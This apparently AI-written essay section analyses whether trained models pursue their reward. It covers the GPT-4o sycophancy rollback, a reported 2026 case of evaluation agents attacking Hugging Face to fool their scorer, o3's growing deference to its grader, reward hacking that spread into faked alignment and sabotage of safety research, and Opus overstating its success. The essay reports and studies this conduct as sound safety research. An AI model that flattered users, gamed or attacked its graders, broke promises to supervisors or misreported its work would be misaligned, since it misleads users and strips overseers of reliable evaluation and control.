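Google's search advertising is a clearer example of a company changing course before it reached the extreme. A search engine that maximised this week's revenue would fill the page with advertisements. In *Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) found that Google users who saw more or worse advertisements gradually learned to ignore them, which lowered later revenue. Google used the results to halve the number of advertisements in mobile search. It was still pursuing revenue, but over a longer period, which lowered the optimal number of advertisements.

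This helps only where the harm eventually hurts the company too, for example when people stop clicking and revenue falls. It doesn't help if a reader comes to despise her neighbours but keeps clicking, which she may do for years.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. It also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

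OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

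What limit analysis says about approval as an objective is familiar from Hubinger's proposals and the tax assistant: the best-scoring answer is the one people like most, even if it is bad for them. The effect of a mixture of signals depends on the weights. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point more than an honest one on user feedback, but half a point less on the main signal. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the advantage of flattery is

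w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5

This is negative until w reaches one third. A company that raises w from 10 per cent to 20 and then to 30 sees no change in the optimum, but at 40 per cent the optimum becomes flattery. OpenAI's account is broadly similar. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so an analyst who examined them one at a time could have approved them all, but the combination may have led to flattery.

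There were forecasts in this case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that reward models learn this preference. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Some of its expert testers also felt that the new model was slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, said that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, but he made this comment after the withdrawal (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

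OpenAI released the update anyway, because its standard evaluations looked good and a trial with a small group of users went well. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model. Flattery improves those measures, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, much as the actuaries' evaluation had the same weakness as the cost score. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release.

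The evidence is still inconclusive, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the new signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which in some cases made flattery worse. Nobody outside the company can repeat the training while leaving out the thumbs data, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain their model with a different target.

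The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The problem was easy to catch because people were already complaining in public about absurd praise, much as overproduction in Wiener's bottle factory would be easy to catch if the owner checked the stock every week. A model with subtler flattery that scored just as well might have stayed in use much longer.

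### The July 2026 break-in

In the last case, agents attacked the scoring itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises that an automated scorer would mark. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

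The objective was to get a pass from the scorer, and the intended goal was to measure whether the agents could do the exercises properly. A mistake in the test made some exercises impossible. No honest attempt at those exercises can pass, so limit analysis implies that any attempt that scores well must involve deceiving the scorer or tampering with it. Everitt and Hutter had described the general problem ten years earlier.

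As far as the investigators could tell, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing the answers. That would have fitted a prediction of score-seeking less well. The agents had already discovered how to produce the answers themselves, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they believed they also needed a convincing history.

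They were wrong about that. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. A system with unlimited knowledge would have done so and stopped. Limit analysis therefore predicts the cheating but not the break-in. The break-in happened because the agents were capable enough to attack another company but mistaken about how their work would be marked.

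The evidence about motives has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. There was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, lists others, such as looking for solutions to particular exercises and obtaining passwords or computing resources that agents could share.

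Some of the behaviour doesn't look like individual score-seeking. Several agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own exercise, so that the others would learn something about the scorer. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would have left those experiments to others. Perhaps these agents cared about the group's scores, or perhaps training had made them helpful to anyone who asked. Either way, an analyst who imagined one agent's objective perfectly optimised would not have expected it to volunteer, and without volunteers the agents would have learned less about the scorer.

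## Studies of trained models: do they pursue what is rewarded?

Limit analysis describes whatever would score highest on an objective, but the trained model may aim at something else, as the agents that volunteered to fail their own exercises suggest. The analyst may then worry about an optimum that the model would never try to reach, or approve an objective and be surprised by what the model does.

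### Reward as a way of shaping a model

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people misunderstand what reward does. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby or that the friends are good company. Few of these thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to value mainly pizza and friends.

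Turner's robot learns in the same way. A person presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, which strengthens its habit of noticing rubbish and binning it. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. AIXI would seize the button, but Turner sees no reason for the robot to do so, because nobody reinforced thoughts about the button. The robot might even avoid pressing it, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of binning rubbish.

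He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. He doesn't expect trained agents to be like this, although they may care about reward a little. If he is right, most predictions that a model will take control of its reward signal are wrong.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose an agent chooses behaviour A with probability p and behaviour B otherwise, and they earn rewards r_A and r_B. In the simplest form of the training methods Turner discusses, the average change in the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

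p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

If seizing the button earns 100 points and binning rubbish earns 1, but the agent tries to seize the button only once in a million attempts, this product is about 0.0001. If it never tries, the product is zero, however large the reward. The product is also zero if A and B earn the same, so reward can't distinguish between two motives that lead to the same actions.

Turner answers two common objections. The first is that textbook theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the best policy. These theorems require the agent to explore very thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents for high reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, and most people don't make that their aim. If an agent earns reward only by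 reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for seeking red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward.

Critics replied that the answer depends on the algorithm. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one does aim at reward. Turner later added a note limiting the post to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without such planning. *Two notions of a goal*, another response, distinguishes the optimisation that adjusts the agent during training from the optimisation the agent does when it chooses actions. Only the agent's own optimisation continues once the system stops learning.

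Turner also left two questions open that matter more now than in 2022. He allowed that training might reinforce thinking about reward if such thinking helped on many different tasks, and he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. Today's leading models learn many different tasks, and they are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have.

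Even in 2022, Turner still thought that reasoning about the highest-scoring policy could suggest possible failures, but that someone then had to check whether training could really produce them. His colleague Quintin Pope added that an AI might want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. In that case, limit analysis would correctly predict what the AI does but be mistaken about why.

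### Falling short of the objective

*Take Goodhart Seriously* reaches a similar starting point from the theory of prediction. It calls the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. In the earlier notation, the assumption requires the trained model f₃ to do as well as f₀, the best of all functions. Approximation, estimation and optimisation error can't be negative, so even a small amount of one makes the assumption false, and real training has all three.

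That is correct but doesn't prove much by itself. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million also violates the assumption, yet the optimum predicts its behaviour very well.

The paper's point about estimation error is more useful. A model that is too small, or whose training ends early, is still learning from the right quantity. A finite sample changes the quantity itself, because the model learns to do well on that sample. Many functions do well on the sample but disagree on other inputs. For example, a vision model that has seen insects mainly among leaves may fail to recognise one on an unusual background. Developers also train general-purpose models in several stages, each with its own objective and a penalty for moving too far from the previous stage, so there may be no single optimum to analyse.

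*Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends limiting optimisation, for example by stopping training early or keeping the model small, rather than concluding that the optimum hardly matters. Its reason is that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. But it goes too far in treating the harmful kind of Goodhart effect as the plausible default. We don't know how heavy the tail of the error is, which is a good reason to be careful but isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

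### Which side a model takes

To test whether a model is pursuing reward, researchers have to separate what the grader rewards from what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it thinks its grader rewards.

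The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. For example, the grader might like list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users like ordinary loops.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
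3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses list comprehensions.

A model that had learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and write comprehensions to please them. The swapped documents force a choice. If R₁ is how often the model uses comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is how often it does so when users prefer them, then

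gap = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve ability and included no safety training, so none of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents involved no grader and instead set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another.

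Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Increase in the odds of breaking the promise |
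|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 times |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 times |

Comparing the two copies with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the model before it read any documents. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty.

There is some evidence that the method measures what it should. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a reward hacker, a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its tests. Its gap, measured as a simple difference in rates, averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the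 unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the behaviour of a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less.

#### What this means for false alarms

Limit analysis is a better guide to a model that pursues reward, because such a model looks for behaviour that scores well. In one case, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and the prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. This is close to Turner's description of a reward optimiser, so an analyst who had used his argument to dismiss the risk would have been wrong about this model.

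Højmark and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers adjusted the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 to counteract its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had apparently been helping it score well.

But a model can only act on its beliefs about its grader, which may be mistaken, as they were for the agents in the July break-in. The o3 tests also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else, such as protection from further changes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several related motives that are at least as plausible as wanting reward and carry different risks.

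Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one attempt, made during a training course, and o3 may have had much more reinforcement learning than Olmo. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way will start to side with its grader.

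Some bad behaviour may be closer to habit, as Turner's argument suggests. A contributor to the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* complains that Anthropic's Opus keeps presenting its work as more successful than it is. The model agrees that its users dislike this, then does it again. The contributor thinks the model is obeying an overpowering urge, not trying to fool a careless judge. Another participant cites the o3 results in reply.

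Both could be right about different models. A model that pursues its grader's approval should change its behaviour when it learns the grader wants something else, while a model acting out of habit should keep behaving the same way. Late versions of o3 changed their behaviour a great deal in this test, but nobody seems to have run it on Opus.

### Varied training

*Physics of RL* turns the first possibility Turner left open, that varied tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, into a mathematical prediction. Its toy model compares reasoning about reward with behaviours that score well without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, and with enough diversity it can do so even if it is very rare at the start.

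An invented example, much simpler than that model, shows the reasoning. Suppose a model begins with a separate trick for each kind of task, and on any task it initially uses the relevant trick a million times as often as it thinks about reward. Both strategies earn full reward, and each time one succeeds, training multiplies its strength by 1.02. Training strengthens each trick only on its own kind of task, but it strengthens thinking about reward on all of them. The developers can run at most 1,000 training steps.

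| Kinds of task | Steps that strengthen each trick | Growth of each trick | Growth of reward-seeking | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 million times | 400 million times | The trick, by a million to 1 |
| 2 | 500 | 20,000 times | 400 million times | The trick, by 50 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 times | 400 million times | Reward-seeking, by 55 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.2 times | 400 million times | Reward-seeking, by about 330 to 1 |

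The reward is equally good in every row, so limit analysis would produce the same result for all four. The example assumes that what the model learns about reward on one task carries over fully to the others, which favours reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

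If that is right, warnings about models gaming their graders are more likely to be false alarms for a narrow model than for a general one. The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they compare stages of one run. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on more and less varied tasks, keeping the amount of training fixed.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that the solution a model learns also depends on which strategies it tries first, because an early lead can grow. In the example above, if thinking about reward had started only a thousand times rarer than the tricks, it would have won with just two kinds of task.

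### A good objective and a bad model

The best-known example of a model pursuing something other than what was rewarded comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent trained with a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right.

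Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles well. The reward was what the designers wanted, and the best policy under it, over all possible levels, is to collect the coin wherever it is. An analyst who considered all those levels would have approved the objective, but one who looked only at the training levels would have found that collecting the coin and running right earned the same reward.

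More varied data can break this tie. If the coin were somewhere else in 50 of every 1,000 levels, and a policy of running right missed it in all 50, that policy would succeed in only 95 per cent of levels. If enough levels had the coin elsewhere, training would favour looking for it.

Reward-seeking is harder to remove. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Moving the coin doesn't separate the two, because the reward moves with it. If the grader makes mistakes, training may even favour the reward-seeking model, which can exploit them. Developers who vary the tasks to fix the other kind of failure may therefore encourage reward-seeking.

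### The malign prior

Limit analysis misses the malign universal prior, raised earlier as an objection to it, in a different way. The problem arises with any finite amount of data but disappears in the limit.

The predictor in this argument gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does. Suppose an honest program predicts all the real observations correctly, and a rival containing agents with their own plans is 10 bits shorter. The rival then starts with about a thousand times the honest program's weight, and more data doesn't change that ratio as long as both predict correctly.

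Then the agents lie about one important question, such as whether a new reactor design is safe. The predictor assigns the true answer a probability of only about one in a thousand. The rival loses all its weight once the true answer is known, but somebody may already have built the reactor.

We can calculate how much damage such lies do to the predictor's score. Because the honest program starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ and is always right, the predictor gives the whole sequence of real observations a probability of at least 2^−ℓ. Its total loss, measured in bits, can therefore never exceed ℓ. Over n predictions,

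average loss ≤ ℓ/n

If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the average loss over a billion predictions is at most a millionth of a bit. A lie like the one about the reactor adds about 10 bits to the total loss, so the predictor can make at most a hundred mistakes that bad. With unlimited data, the average loss is zero and the predictor passes, even though a single lie at the wrong moment could be disastrous.

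The loss scores the question about the reactor like any other, and the right answer is still optimal. The predictor goes wrong because it is asked this question before it has the data to rule out the rival. Even infinite data would help only if it included the kind of situation in which the agents lie, and nobody can guarantee that in practice.

It isn't clear that neural networks contain anything similar, but the arithmetic still applies to a model that behaves perfectly during training and plans to misbehave once. Its average training loss would not reveal the plan, however long training lasted.

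### Misconduct that nobody rewarded

Models can also pick up bad behaviour that isn't rewarded. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on real exercises where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports that it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research on AI safety.

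An analyst using limit analysis would have rejected these programming exercises, because cheating scored as well as solving them, and would have predicted code that fools the tests. But the analyst would have had no reason to expect sabotage of safety research, because it earned no points in the exercises.

One of the remedies shows how little the reward determined the model's broader behaviour. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the broader misconduct went away, even though the exercises and the reward were the same. Apparently, the model had learned something different from cheating with permission than from cheating without it. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did making the later safety training more diverse.

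Other researchers have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found some broader misconduct outside Anthropic's training environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, trained with reinforcement learning alone, learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways. The training exercises were more varied than the Institute's but probably less realistic than Anthropic's. The missing documents might explain why the result differed from Anthropic's, but so might the models or the exercises. Reward hacking can lead to broader misconduct, but nobody can yet say how likely that is for a given model.

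#### Traits that spread by association

An unrewarded trait can also become common because it tends to occur alongside good answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in how common a trait is = Cov(trait, score) / average score

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers to maths problems are boastful. The boastful answers are right 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, so the average score is 0.51 and the covariance between boasting and score is 0.009. If training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its score, the share of boastful answers rises to 11.8 per cent after one round. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 81 per cent after 20 rounds, although nobody rewarded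 boasting itself.

At the optimum, every answer is correct, boastful or not, so all answers score the same and limit analysis gives another tie. Selection for boasting then stops, but the boasting that has already spread remains. Real training changes models in more complicated ways, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

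### Judging the system as well as the objective

A defender of limit analysis can reply that none of these misses counts against it. Hubinger wrote his definition to test loss functions, and he treats what a model actually learns as a separate problem, called inner alignment. The objectives in CoinRun and the predictor should both pass the test, because coins and accuracy were the right things to reward.

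This is a fair defence of the test, but it makes passing much less reassuring. In a later essay, Turner goes further and rejects the plan of perfecting an objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he thinks each step contains a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Training can produce a bad model from a good objective, and it might also produce a good model from an imperfect one.

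But flaws in an objective matter even if Turner is right about what models value. In the experiments with a weak maths judge, worthless answers became more common because the judge accepted them, and this could happen even if the model didn't value reward. Turner himself says that reward strengthens whatever leads to it, which includes exploits a model finds by chance. Developers therefore still have good reason to look for flaws in the reward, though they shouldn't expect the model to find every one.

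To judge a system, they also need evidence about the model itself:

1. Which of the high-scoring behaviours does the model already produce, at least occasionally? Training can strengthen only these, and as the SimHack forecasts showed, the timing depends on the training recipe.
2. What else went along with reward in training? Developers can separate the two, as researchers did by moving the coin, and see which one the model follows.
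3. Does its behaviour depend on what it believes about the grader? Testing versions from several stages of training shows whether this is getting stronger.
4. Have traits that nobody rewarded become more common, especially dishonesty or sabotage in unrelated tasks?

Trained models differ a lot in how often they cheat when they have the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1 per cent, while models from several other companies had rates above 10 per cent. Analysing the scenarios alone would not have revealed these differences, because every model had the same opportunities to cheat.

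These tests can also fail. Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-5.5 could recognise a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user for that reason. They used invented documents partly to avoid this. Searches through records of real behaviour can also easily miss incidents. Anthropic's first search of its own records for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.
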